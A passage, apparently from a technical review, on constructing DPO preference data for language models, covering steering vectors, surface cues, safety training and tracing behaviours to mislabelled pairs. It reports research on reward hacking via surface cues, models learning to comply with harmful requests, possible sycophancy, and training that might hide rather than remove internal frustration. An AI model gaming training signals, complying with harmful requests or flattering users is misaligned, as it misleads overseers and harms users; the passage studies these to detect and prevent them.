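To choose the strengths, Chen and colleagues generated responses to 20,000 instructions at several strengths and scored them with ArmoRM, the reward model that Xiao and colleagues also used. This meant they didn't have to train a model for each candidate strength. The fourth column of the table gives the share of pairs in which the chosen response, steered at +0.1, scored higher than the rejected one. The last two columns give the average score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, which the researchers used afterwards to check their choice.

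| Size of $\gamma$ | Mean score, vector added | Mean score, vector subtracted | Pairs in the right order | Benchmarks, varying the chosen side | Benchmarks, varying the rejected side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.44 | 17.23 | 87.2% | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| 0.03 | 17.48 | 17.19 | 89.8% | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 0.05 | 17.51 | 17.16 | 93.5% | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| 0.1 | 17.62 | 16.21 | 94.8% | 76.9 | 74.8 |
| 0.3 | 17.02 | 15.21 | 99.2% | 75.4 | 71.5 |
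| 0.5 | 16.74 | 14.45 | 99.8% | 73.2 | 68.8 |

For the chosen response they used a strength of 0.1, which had the highest mean score. For the rejected response they used −0.05, the mildest strength that put more than 90% of pairs in the right order (−0.03 just missed this threshold). If the share of wrongly ordered pairs is the same in the training data, about 6,400 of the 98,000 training pairs would be in the wrong order.

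A strength of −0.5 would make nearly every label correct, but it lowered the benchmark average by 8 points. The researchers argue that a very large gap between the two responses makes them trivial to tell apart. This agrees with the sampling experiments, where the worst response in a large batch was a poor choice for the rejected response.

Steering makes responses worse much more easily than it makes them better. Adding the vector at higher strengths raised the mean score by at most about 0.2 over the weakest positive strength, whereas subtracting it lowered the score by up to 2.8. Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that positive steering affected the trained model more, which is consistent with Pan and colleagues' results on the quality of chosen responses.

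They also claim that 100 instructions are enough to choose the strengths, which takes less than one GPU hour. This is doubtful for the 90% rule, because a share of about 90% measured on 100 pairs has a standard error of 3 percentage points, too large to reliably separate 89.8% from 93.5%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to just under 1 point. The paper reports a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points between random samples of 100, far less than chance alone should produce.

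To choose which layers to steer, the researchers compared layers 2–12, 10–20 and 20–30. Layers 10–20 gave the best AlpacaEval results after training at every strength they tried, and also produced the responses with the highest reward scores. They attribute this to early layers not yet representing the meaning of the whole text and late layers being more specialised for the task. They steered layers 12–24 in models with 36 layers and layers 16–32 in models with 48.

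These settings don't carry over to other steering methods. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steers a reasoning model at a single layer and multiplies the vector by the length of the current activations, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the activations. A strength of 0.1 therefore means different things in the two papers, and a developer has to select the settings again for each method and model.

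### Benchmark results

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard. In Self-Rewarding, the model judges its own samples. In Self-Refine, the model improves its own samples, and one of the original samples becomes the rejected response. The costs are for Llama 3.

| Preference data | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2 7B, Arena-Hard | Cost |
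|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 5.59 | 2.7 | 9.95 | 3.8 | – |
| UltraFeedback | 12.68 | 9.5 | 16.26 | 11.2 | – |
| Best and worst of 5 samples | 16.52 | 13.9 | 17.24 | 15.3 | $270 |
| Self-Rewarding | 16.02 | 13.5 | 16.46 | 14.7 | $287 |
| Self-Refine | 18.38 | 14.2 | 17.39 | 16.2 | $210 |
| Steering, general vector only | 16.07 | 13.4 | 17.24 | 14.9 | – |
| Steering, three specific vectors | 18.63 | 14.5 | 19.13 | 15.6 | – |
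| Steering, all four vectors | 23.22 | 16.4 | 20.00 | 17.0 | $149 |

Steering with all four vectors gave the best result in every column, but steering with the general vector alone did no better than ranking five samples. The advantage therefore depends on having several vectors and matching each instruction to one of them. It may also depend on the general vector being poor, since its prompts mix so many qualities.

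Steering had a much smaller lead in two further models, Qwen2.5 3B and 14B, which the researchers trained on 10,000 instructions selected from 30,000. It beat the best alternative, Self-Refine, by 0.37 points on the 3B model and 0.31 on the 14B model. Both differences are well within the usual error of AlpacaEval. The filter also had fewer candidates for each instruction it selected.

When the researchers instead had the models write the pairs under the opposing system prompts, training brought almost no improvement over SFT.

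### How much of the gain comes from steering

The method changes both the prompts and the responses. A smaller experiment on Llama 3 8B, with 20,000 instructions in each run, separates the effects of the two changes. The table gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Instructions | Best and worst of 5 samples | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, random | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| UltraFeedback, filtered | 12.0 | 13.9 |
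| Written by the model, random | 15.0 | 17.1 |
| Written by the model, filtered | 16.0 | 18.0 |

From the top left to the bottom right, the win rate rises by 7.6 points. When the changes are made one at a time, switching to the model's own instructions adds 4.6 points, filtering adds 1.0 and steering adds 2.0. Steering thus accounts for about a quarter of the gain and the new prompts for more than half. The new prompts would help a developer who uses ordinary sampling just as much.

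A two-point difference is close to the error of a single run, but Chen and colleagues also tried two other sources of instructions, and steering beat sampling in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.9 points. Filtering also helped every time, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues don't state which instructions the sampling baselines in the main table used, so the prompts may also account for some of the lead there.

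### What the cost figure includes

The paper's headline saving of 48.1% is relative to Self-Rewarding. The saving is 45% relative to ranking five samples, because the method generates two responses per instruction instead of five, and adding a vector takes very little computation compared with the layer itself.

The $149 figure seems to leave out part of the filtering. It includes 8.6 GPU hours for scoring 100,000 instructions, but the researchers selected those from a million. At the same rate, scoring the full million would take 86 hours and bring the total to about $309, more than the cost of ranking samples. The cost table also has no separate entry for writing the million instructions. A developer who already has suitable prompts could skip both steps, though leaving out the filter would probably lower the AlpacaEval score by about one point.

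### Steered text becomes repetitive

A steering vector pushes every response in the same direction, which may make the responses resemble one another. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect and tested whether steered text is good training data. They trained classifiers that detect bad responses, not models that learn preferences, so their results are only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

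They steered two models, OLMo 2 7B and 32B, towards four faults: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination, and unfaithfulness to a source text. Each steering vector came from 128 pairs of good and bad examples. They compared four ways of computing the vector and ten steering strengths, with responses of up to 256 tokens.

Stronger steering made the fault clearer and the text less coherent, as earlier studies had found. It also made the responses more alike. The researchers measured this by compressing all the responses to a set of prompts together, because text with repeated phrases compresses better. As steering strength rose, diversity on this measure fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault. The variety of words within a single response fell much less. A developer who reads only a few steered responses could therefore miss that hundreds share the same phrases.

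Steering also changed the length of the responses, mostly making them shorter for the 7B model and longer for the 32B model. The 32B model was harder to steer well. On a combined measure of the fault's strength, coherence and word variety, the 7B model was significantly better in 8 of 16 comparisons and the 32B model in 2.

For the classifier test, Deshpande and colleagues replaced the bad examples in a training set with text from the steered 7B model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the modified set and tested it on real responses. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random bad response as more likely to be bad than a random good one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

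| Fault | Real bad examples | Prompted | Steered, best of 28 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

The best steered data beat prompted data for three of the four faults, but this comparison favours steering because it compares the best of 28 runs with steered data to a single run with prompted data. Only 29 of the 112 steering settings beat prompting. In a further test that steered one layer at a time, 12 of 24 settings beat it, bringing the total to 41 of 136, or 30%.

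For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the classifier tended to perform worse with settings that the judge scored as producing the fault more clearly. Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, each scaled from 0 to 1. This average is low whenever one of the three is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. The harmonic mean's correlation with the classifier's performance was positive for every fault but never above 0.49 when steering covered all layers, so it is more reliable for ruling out bad settings than for finding the best one.

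A classifier needs varied examples because it has to recognise faults it hasn't seen. Repetition could matter for a different reason in preference training with DPO, where a phrase that recurs only in the rejected responses becomes a surface cue for telling them from the chosen ones. Chen and colleagues did not measure the diversity of their steered responses. Their steering strengths were mild, judging by their reward model's scores, but a developer could easily check for repetition by compressing the chosen and rejected sets separately and comparing the compression ratios.

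### When the vector is wrong

Steering vectors don't work equally well for every trait or every prompt. Deshpande and colleagues cite earlier research in which many concepts could not be steered at all, and in which steering had the opposite effect on some prompts even when it worked on average. In a preference dataset, such a prompt produces a pair with the labels reversed. This may explain some of the 6.5% of pairs that Chen and colleagues' reward model ranked the wrong way.

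The examples used to compute the vector can also be faulty. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately corrupted part of the data for six behaviours, including power-seeking and resistance to correction. Each vector was the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour, computed from 800 pairs of examples.

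Replacing up to 40% of the data with random characters had little effect. Swapping the labels of some pairs did more harm, mainly once the share exceeded 20%. The reason is simple. If $d$ is the correct mean difference and a share $p$ of the pairs has swapped labels, the new vector is on average

$$(1-p)\,d-p\,d=(1-2p)\,d.$$

With 20% of the pairs swapped, the vector still points in the right direction but has only 60% of its length, and with 40% swapped it has 20%. Tuning the strength afterwards can make up for most of this. PCA on the raw differences is even less affected. Reversing a difference doesn't change the line it lies on, so only the final choice of sign could go wrong.

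Consistent errors in the data are more serious. When the experimenters replaced part of the data with examples of another behaviour, the vector shifted towards that behaviour, and steering often produced some of it. This side effect could go unnoticed if the intended behaviour remained strong. Giving less weight to outlying examples removed most of the effect, except when the two behaviours already had similar directions.

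That remedy wouldn't help with a flaw in the system prompts, because such a flaw affects every example and leaves no outliers. If "You are a dishonest assistant" also makes the model more likely to write curtly, every difference will contain some curtness. Subtracting the vector will then make the rejected responses curt as well as dishonest, and DPO will train the model against both.

The source of the examples can also matter. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports that a vector for Tülu 3 8B worked better when built from examples the model had probably seen in training than from the same number of randomly selected examples. This differs from the stability that Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because their contrast came from two fixed prompts rather than from the examples.

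Vitenko's experiments test the assumption that subtracting a vector produces the opposite of adding it. Vitenko wanted to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3 models by discouraging them from rechecking their work. Adding the vector to a 1.7B model cut the length of its answers to school mathematics problems by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. Subtracting it did increase rechecking, but the effect was far larger. At the same strength on a different set of questions, answers became more than three times as long, and 55% of them reached the length limit. A quarter of that strength nearly doubled the number of paragraphs that expressed doubt.

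Vitenko also built a separate vector meant to encourage doubt. It did not add doubt at any strength, and it was almost at right angles to the first vector (cosine 0.022), so vectors built for opposite goals need not point in opposite directions. In this case, reversing a vector that worked was better than building a new one. This supports using a single vector for both the chosen and rejected responses, though the strength must be set separately for each.

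### Steering one response or both

A developer could also steer only the rejected response and leave the chosen one as the model's ordinary output, as Lee and colleagues did with a classifier. An approximation shows what this changes. For a small strength $\gamma$, steering changes the log-probability of a response $y$ by roughly

$$\gamma\,s(y)+\gamma^2 q(y),$$

apart from a constant. Here $s(y)$ is positive for responses that the vector favours, and $q(y)$ is positive for responses that become more common when steering goes in either direction, such as clumsy ones. If the chosen responses have strength $a$ and the rejected ones $-b$, then

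$$\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\approx(a+b)\,s(y)+(a^2-b^2)\,q(y)+C.$$

In Pan and colleagues' formula, the DPO target multiplies the reference model's probability by this ratio raised to the power $1/\beta$. The table uses $\beta=0.1$.

| Steered responses | $a$ | $b$ | Weight on $s$ | Weight on $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, as in Chen and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.5 | +0.075 |
| Both, equal strength | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0 |
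| Chosen only | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Rejected only | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.025 |

All four options train the model in the same main direction, but they differ in how steering's damage to the text affects training. Training favours clumsy text if only the chosen response is steered, and discourages it if only the rejected response is steered. Steering both at equal strength cancels this effect. The approximation fails at high strengths, and the weights, like the formula, indicate direction more than size.

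Judging by Chen and colleagues' figures, the chosen response seems to score higher mainly because of its own steering. When the rejected response was steered with a strength of only −0.01, which is almost no steering, the chosen response still scored higher in 87.2% of pairs. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on pairs in which only one response was steered, so it isn't known how much the negative steering contributes to the final result.

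Vitenko compared steered with unsteered data in preference training. Qwen3 8B solved 6,268 mathematics problems with and without steering, and each set of solutions yielded 2,477 preference pairs. The table shows how much shorter the trained models' reasoning became on 1,000 new problems with steering switched off.

| Training | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the shortest correct unsteered solutions | 0.2% | −0.52 |
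| SFT on the shortest correct steered solutions | 33.2% | −0.85 |
| DPO on pairs from unsteered solutions | 8.5% | −0.12 |
| DPO on pairs from steered solutions | 9.7% | −0.40 |

The model learned most of the shorter style by imitating steered solutions, but steering made almost no difference to DPO. The pattern was the same for a 1.7B model. Each result comes from a single training run on one family of models, and all the problems were in math. The unsteered pairs already taught the model to be somewhat briefer, so steering could add less than it would for a trait that the model rarely shows on its own.

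## What the model learns from unintended differences within a pair

DPO trains on every consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, because nothing in its loss specifies the quality the developer had in mind. In Geng and colleagues' test, the pairs differed by a single bold section, and the trained model wrote nearly everything in bold.

How much a difference counts depends on how regular it is. Suppose a developer wants a model to name its sources, and 60% of the chosen responses do so, compared with 40% of the rejected ones. By accident, 90% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones also open with a greeting. If the two features are independent, each adds its own term to $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, the ratio in Pan and colleagues' formula. Naming a source instead of leaving it out adds

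$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}-\log\frac{0.4}{0.6}=0.81,$$

while the greeting adds

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}-\log\frac{0.1}{0.9}=4.39.$$

The greeting therefore has more than five times the weight of the intended lesson. It is probably also easier to learn, because it is nearly the same few tokens every time.

### Steering compared with opposing prompts

Chen and colleagues steered both responses with one vector. They also had the same models write one response under a positive system prompt and the other under a negative one, then trained on the pairs with DPO. They blame surface cues for the failure of this simpler method. The table shows the reward accuracy at several training steps and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The steering win rates are for the general vector alone.

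| Model and pairs | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 600 | Win rate before DPO | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, opposing prompts | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5.59 | 5.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, steering | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.59 | 16.07 |
| Qwen2 7B, opposing prompts | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 9.75 |
| Qwen2 7B, steering | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 9.95 | 17.24 |

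With 128 pairs per step, the models had been trained on 6,400 pairs by step 50. By then they ranked most of the prompted pairs correctly but did little better than chance on the steered ones.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model told to be helpful adds phrases such as "I'm happy to help!", while one told to be unhelpful writes curtly. DPO can then lower its loss by favouring the polite phrases, without improving the answers. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model does well on the training measure but not on what that measure is meant to capture.

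The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not count polite phrases, compare lengths or measure any other cue. They also don't say which opposing prompts they used in this test. The negative prompt behind their general vector describes a "bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant" and includes an instruction to share false information when necessary. If the test used prompts like that, many rejected responses would have been insulting or plainly wrong, and the model could have distinguished them by their content.

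Such pairs could fail even without a surface cue, because training would mostly discourage text that a fine-tuned model rarely writes. The chosen responses also may not have been much better than ordinary ones, since telling a small model to be truthful and interesting doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

The steering vectors also came from opposing prompts and may carry some of the same cues, so the two methods may differ mainly in strength. Steering that was too strong also gave worse results. A fairer test would use milder prompts, or strengthen the steering until both methods had the same early reward accuracy.

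Reward accuracy can be high even if the model has not found a shortcut. If a developer pairs polite answers with rude ones to teach politeness, reward accuracy should rise quickly, and the model will have learned politeness as intended. Opposing prompts can also work. RLCD achieved gains with them, although its prompts were short and closely matched, and it trained a reward model instead of using DPO. The result from Chen and colleagues is good evidence against the prompts they used, but only weak evidence about why those prompts worked poorly.

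### Safety training with responses from several models

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of preference pairs for safety training, using six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first had supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then three epochs of DPO on 10,000 pairs, which always used the same safety prompts.

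The researchers tested the models on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), and the attack success rate is the percentage of replies that scored 5. The last column of the table shows the average of the published results for all six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
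| Preferred response from the original dataset | Model's own | 64 | 68 | 56.5 |
| A larger open model's | Model's own | 50 | 68 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 56 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Best from the six models | Worst from the six | 26 | 40 | 28.3 |
| Preferred response from the original dataset | Other response from the dataset | 27 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from the 11 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
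| Best of the model's own samples | Worst of its own samples | 16 | 29 | 14.3 |

Every model had its lowest rate when trained on pairs from its own samples. Repeating the experiment with prompts from another safety dataset gave the same result. Using responses from GPT-4o or a larger model as the chosen ones gave some of the worst results, although a developer might expect a model to learn the most from them.

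Ordinary benchmarks showed little sign of such differences. When Wang and colleagues built general-purpose pairs from the same sources, each model's average over five benchmarks varied by no more than about two points. Some individual scores changed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU after training on GPT-4o's responses, compared with 47% after training on the original preference data, but a higher TruthfulQA score offset this in the average.

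Wang and colleagues attribute the safety results to surface cues. They trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. When GPT-4o had written the chosen responses, the classifier separated the two almost perfectly. With the model's own samples, its scores for the two overlapped. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs but declined slowly on the others.

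Across all models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. The researchers suggest that training on pairs that are very easy to separate rewards shortcuts, while pairs that are very hard to separate may have weak or contradictory labels. They don't give a target value for the classifier's loss, and the finding is a correlation across datasets that also differ in other ways.

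One of those differences is how the pairs got their labels. In the first three rows of the table, nobody compared the two responses, and the model's own response was always the rejected one. These models had already had safety training, so some of their own responses were probably good refusals, and DPO would have made those less likely. In the other four rows, a person or a reward model judged which response was better. The attack success rate was 54% to 57% in the first three rows and 14% to 28% in the other four.

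The original human-labelled pairs support this explanation. Neither response in these pairs came from the model being trained, yet training on them led to less than half the attack success rate that training on the GPT-4o pairs did. The researchers' table omits results for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the worst pairs made the models worse or just failed to improve them.

The last two rows are a better test of mixing sources, because a reward model labelled the pairs in both. The mixed pool did about 8 points worse. It did better on a second measure, which looks for stock refusal phrases, with an average attack success rate of 36% for the pool of 11 models and 54% for the model's own samples. GPT-4o's scores are probably more reliable, since a model can decline without a stock phrase. By the phrase measure, attacks on Mistral-7B-v0.3 succeeded 68% of the time after training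 on its own samples, but GPT-4o gave the highest harm score to only 3% of the model's replies.

The disagreement between the two measures somewhat supports the surface-cue explanation. Models trained on the mixed pool seem to have used more of the usual refusal wording while giving slightly more harmful answers.

Wang and colleagues also tried to find the cue by removing possible cues one at a time from the pairs in the first row of the table. The attack success rate was 51% before any were removed.

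| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Equal average length for chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| No stray markers, speaker labels or list symbols | 60% |
| Only pairs whose responses are equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

None of these changes solved the problem. With 100 test requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so even the rise to 60% may be due to chance. The researchers conclude that a subtler cue is responsible. But if the rule for labelling the pairs is the main problem, removing cues would not help much, because good refusals would remain among the rejected responses.

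### Tracing a behaviour to particular pairs

A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour after training can look for the pairs that caused it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* with OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released the preference data and the version of the model from before DPO. The data contain 378,341 pairs, built much like those for Tülu 3, with GPT-4o grading responses from a pool of 20 models.

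DPO made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests when they were worded in a certain ordinary way. On 120 such prompts, the SFT model almost never complied, while the DPO model complied 7.6% of the time. A larger version of OLMo 2 complied 25% of the time. Standard safety tests don't use this wording, so they would miss the problem.

The method compares two changes in activations, both measured in the SFT model:

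1. The researchers take a prompt on which the two models behave differently. They feed the SFT model the prompt with the DPO model's response $r_1$, and then with the SFT model's own response $r_0$.
2. They average the activations over the tokens of each response and subtract one average from the other. The result is the direction of the change in behaviour.
3. They do the same for every preference pair, subtracting the rejected response's average from the chosen one's.
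4. They rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between these two directions.

If $\bar a(x,y)$ is the average activation at one layer over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the two directions are

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(x,r_1)-\bar a(x,r_0),\qquad v_{\text{pair}}=\bar a(x',y_w)-\bar a(x',y_l),$$

where $x'$ is the prompt of the preference pair. A similarity near 1 means that the pair's chosen response differs from its rejected one in much the same way as the new behaviour differs from the old. A pair with a strongly negative similarity trains the model in the opposite direction.

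Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour direction over 150 prompts and, as a check, added the average to the SFT model's activations. Compliance rose from almost nothing to 29% on prompts with the unusual wording but hardly changed on harmful requests without it.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was consistently a harmful request, with the response that complied labelled as chosen and the one that refused labelled as rejected. The unwanted behaviour therefore came partly from labelling errors in the automatic grading.

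The researchers tested whether these pairs were the cause by removing them or swapping their chosen and rejected responses, then repeating DPO from the SFT model. With the original data, 7.6% of replies were harmful. The table shows the percentage after each change.

| Number of pairs | Top-ranked pairs removed | Random pairs removed | Top-ranked pairs swapped | Random pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
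| 3,000 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| 12,000 | 3.3 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 30,000 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful replies by 63%. Swapping them cut harmful replies by 78%, but the evidence for swapping is less consistent. Swapping the 12,000 top-ranked pairs reduced harmful replies less than swapping 12,000 random pairs, and swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate by about a third. The results for random removal vary by 1.5 points, which suggests that small differences between runs mean little.

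Removal had few side effects. The GSM8K mathematics score stayed at about 73%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.8% to 9.2%. Swapping the labels on 30,000 pairs lowered the mathematics score to 68.2% and raised refusals of harmless requests to 11.2%. Swapping the labels on random pairs did almost as much damage, so the cause was probably the number of reversed labels, most of which were unrelated to the behaviour.

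A language model that scored the harmfulness of both responses was better at finding the first 3,000 pairs to remove, and removing them brought the rate down to 3.5%. Removing more pairs did not lower the rate further. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $500, compared with $30 for the activation method, and a judge model also has to be told what to look for.

Xiao and Aranguri used the same similarities to find changes that nobody had specified in advance. They compared random samples of user prompts and preference pairs, then grouped the pairs with similar patterns. The chosen responses had bold headings in one group and were wordier in another. Both differences had affected the model. After DPO, its use of bold markers on 500 ordinary prompts rose from 1.1 to 6.1 per response, and its replies to short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34. A person still had to read each group and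 decide what its pairs had in common.

The researchers also used the ranking to find the four models whose chosen responses appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs, relative to how many each had written. They then removed every pair with a response from any of these models. Harmful replies fell to 2.3%, or to 1.2% with a variant that ranked each pair by its closest match among the 150 prompts. The filtering removed at least a quarter of the data. The researchers don't report removing four random models for comparison, so the size of the cut may explain part of the improvement.

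### Calm replies over frustrated ones

A small share of the large OLMo 2 dataset taught the model a behavior that nobody intended. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) shows how widely a behavior taught on purpose can generalize from a few hundred pairs. When a user repeatedly rejects its answers, Google's Gemma 3 27B often writes replies full of self-reproach, some of which become incoherent. The researchers wanted to make the model's replies calmer.

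They built the pairs from number puzzles that have no solution:

1. Gemma attempted a puzzle and a simulated user rejected the answer, for up to three attempts in all.
2. To get calm replies, the researchers added reassuring text to the user's messages. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1.
3. They removed the reassuring text and used the calm replies as the chosen responses.
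4. The rejected responses were replies to the same puzzles that scored at least 3, taken from the same point in the conversation.

This produced 280 pairs. Two-thirds of the rejected responses scored 3 (moderate frustration), and only eight scored 7 or more. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for one epoch (35 updates) with $\beta=0.1$ and a batch size of eight.

The share of Gemma's replies that scored 5 or higher for frustration across the tests fell from 35% before training to 0.3% afterwards. As with the persona training by Maiya and colleagues, the change reached well beyond the prompts in the pairs. The pairs covered only puzzles and at most three turns, while the tests included factual questions, requests from real users, hostile or sarcastic rejections, and conversations of eight turns. The effect also appeared when another model improvised ways to provoke anger, fear, sadness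 or frustration. Gemma's scores fell to about the level of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B but stayed above those of two other model families.

The narrow contrast may be one reason so few pairs were enough. Gemma wrote both responses to the same puzzle after the same number of rejections, so frustration was probably the most consistent difference between them. The contrast also seems to have been necessary, since supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies, mixed with ordinary training data, did not reduce frustration.

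Length was probably a surface cue in the pairs as well. The calm replies prepared for fine-tuning, which also supplied the DPO data, averaged 380 words, compared with 698 for Gemma's usual replies to the same puzzles. If the 280 pairs had a similar gap, DPO could have taught the model to write less, but reply length changed little. Replies to puzzles with hostile or disappointed users went from 447 to 433 words on average, and replies to simple questions from 321 to 342. A cue in the data doesn't always have a large effect, especially in such a short training run.

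Another difference may have had more influence. In all three pairs that Soligo and colleagues excerpt, the chosen reply expresses appreciation for the user's objections and the rejected one doesn't. After training, one of Gemma's replies to a puzzle begins "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!" Three pairs and one reply are too few to establish a pattern, but they raise the question, which the study leaves open, of whether the model has become more willing to accept users' mistaken objections.

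The calmer style didn't measurably lower scores on the benchmarks the researchers tried, which covered mathematics, science, general reasoning, common misconceptions and emotional understanding. The model's main weakness was in continuing replies that were already very frustrated. 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or higher, about the same as for the base model. The model learned from the pairs to avoid starting such a reply, but didn't reliably learn how to recover from one.

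The training could also have hidden the frustration without changing what produces it inside the model. Soligo and colleagues found some evidence against this. Adapters in layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as adapters in every layer, while training only from layer 40 onwards had little effect. Emotional signals in the middle layers also became weaker. The researchers still warn that training a more capable model in this way might suppress only the visible signs.

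### Checks on a batch

A developer can find many unintended differences before training. The simplest check is to predict the label from length alone. Suppose a batch has 1,000 pairs, and in 50 of them the two responses are equally long. The other 950 divide as follows:

| Difference in length | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter | "Longer is chosen" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 tokens | 200 | 180 | 53% |
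| 51–200 tokens | 240 | 100 | 71% |
| Over 200 tokens | 200 | 30 | 87% |
| Total | 640 | 310 | 67% |

The rule "the longer response is the chosen one" is right for 665 of the 1,000 pairs, counting half of the 50 ties as correct. If length were unrelated to the labels, the rule would be right for about 500, with a standard error of 16. Length is therefore a strong cue in this batch, mainly because of the pairs with large differences in length.

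The developer could delete 330 random pairs in which the chosen response is longer, which would leave 310 of each kind. The rule of picking the longer response would then do no better than chance overall, but length would still help predict which response was chosen. Among pairs that differ by more than 200 tokens, the longer response would be chosen in about 97 and the shorter one in 30, so the rule would still be right 76% of the time. Among pairs that differ by 50 tokens or fewer, the shorter response would now usually be chosen. A model could learn to prefer much longer answers but not slightly longer ones.

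Balancing each row separately is better. Keeping 180 pairs of each kind from the first row, 100 from the second and 30 from the third, along with the 50 ties, also leaves 670 pairs, but length no longer predicts the label in any row. The length control in *More is Less* only matched the averages, so it could have left a similar cue.

Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses makes sense only if length is not part of what the model is meant to learn. When the chosen responses are longer because they explain more, deleting those pairs also removes useful examples. A developer should read some of the pairs before deciding whether to delete them.

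A simple classifier can test many cues at once. The developer describes each response by features unrelated to the intended trait, such as its length, its first word, and the number of list items, bold phrases and apologies. The developer also randomizes the order of the two responses in each pair so that the classifier can't use their position. The classifier is trained on most of the pairs and then predicts which response is labeled as preferred in each of the rest.

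Checking which features the classifier relies on is more useful than setting an accuracy cutoff, because no particular accuracy separates good batches from bad ones. High accuracy may be a good sign if the classifier uses features of the intended trait, since refusals and harmful answers should be easy to tell apart. But if it gets 90% of the labels right from formatting alone, the developer should change the data.

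The pairs worth reading first are the ones the classifier predicts most confidently. Reading fifty of the easiest will often reveal a repeated phrase or a comment that the response is bad on purpose. Pairs that the classifier gets confidently wrong are also worth reading, because some of them will be mislabelled. The faulty pairs in the OLMo 2 data were easy to recognise once Xiao and Aranguri had ranked them.

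Reward accuracy that rises very fast in the first steps of training, as it did with the opposing prompts, is another warning sign. The speed of the rise depends on the learning rate and batch size, so a developer should compare batches of pairs under the same settings. A developer can also write a few dozen test pairs in which the chosen response has the trait but the rejected response has the cue, such as a short, correct answer chosen over a long, wrong one. If reward accuracy is 95% on the training data but 40% on these pairs, the model is probably learning from length.

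Some effects will appear only after training, often in behaviour that the pairs were not meant to change. To find them, the developer can run the old and new models on a few hundred ordinary prompts and compare the length and formatting of their answers. The developer should also compare whether the models refuse harmful and harmless requests, each worded in several ways, and how they respond when a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken.

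## When lowering the rejected response's probability harms the model

Pairs with no surface cue can still harm a model, because the DPO loss can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −85, and $\beta=0.1$.

| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −80 | −85 | 0 | 0.693 |
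| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −75 | −95 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Both fall | −90 | −125 | 3.0 | 0.049 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although the chosen response's probability has fallen to about 1/22,000 of its original value. The pair counts as correct for reward accuracy in the last two rows.

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so when the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses gain it. The amount is negligible for a single pair, because two long responses have almost no probability to begin with. But the same update can also lower the probability of many similar good answers and raise the probability of worse ones.

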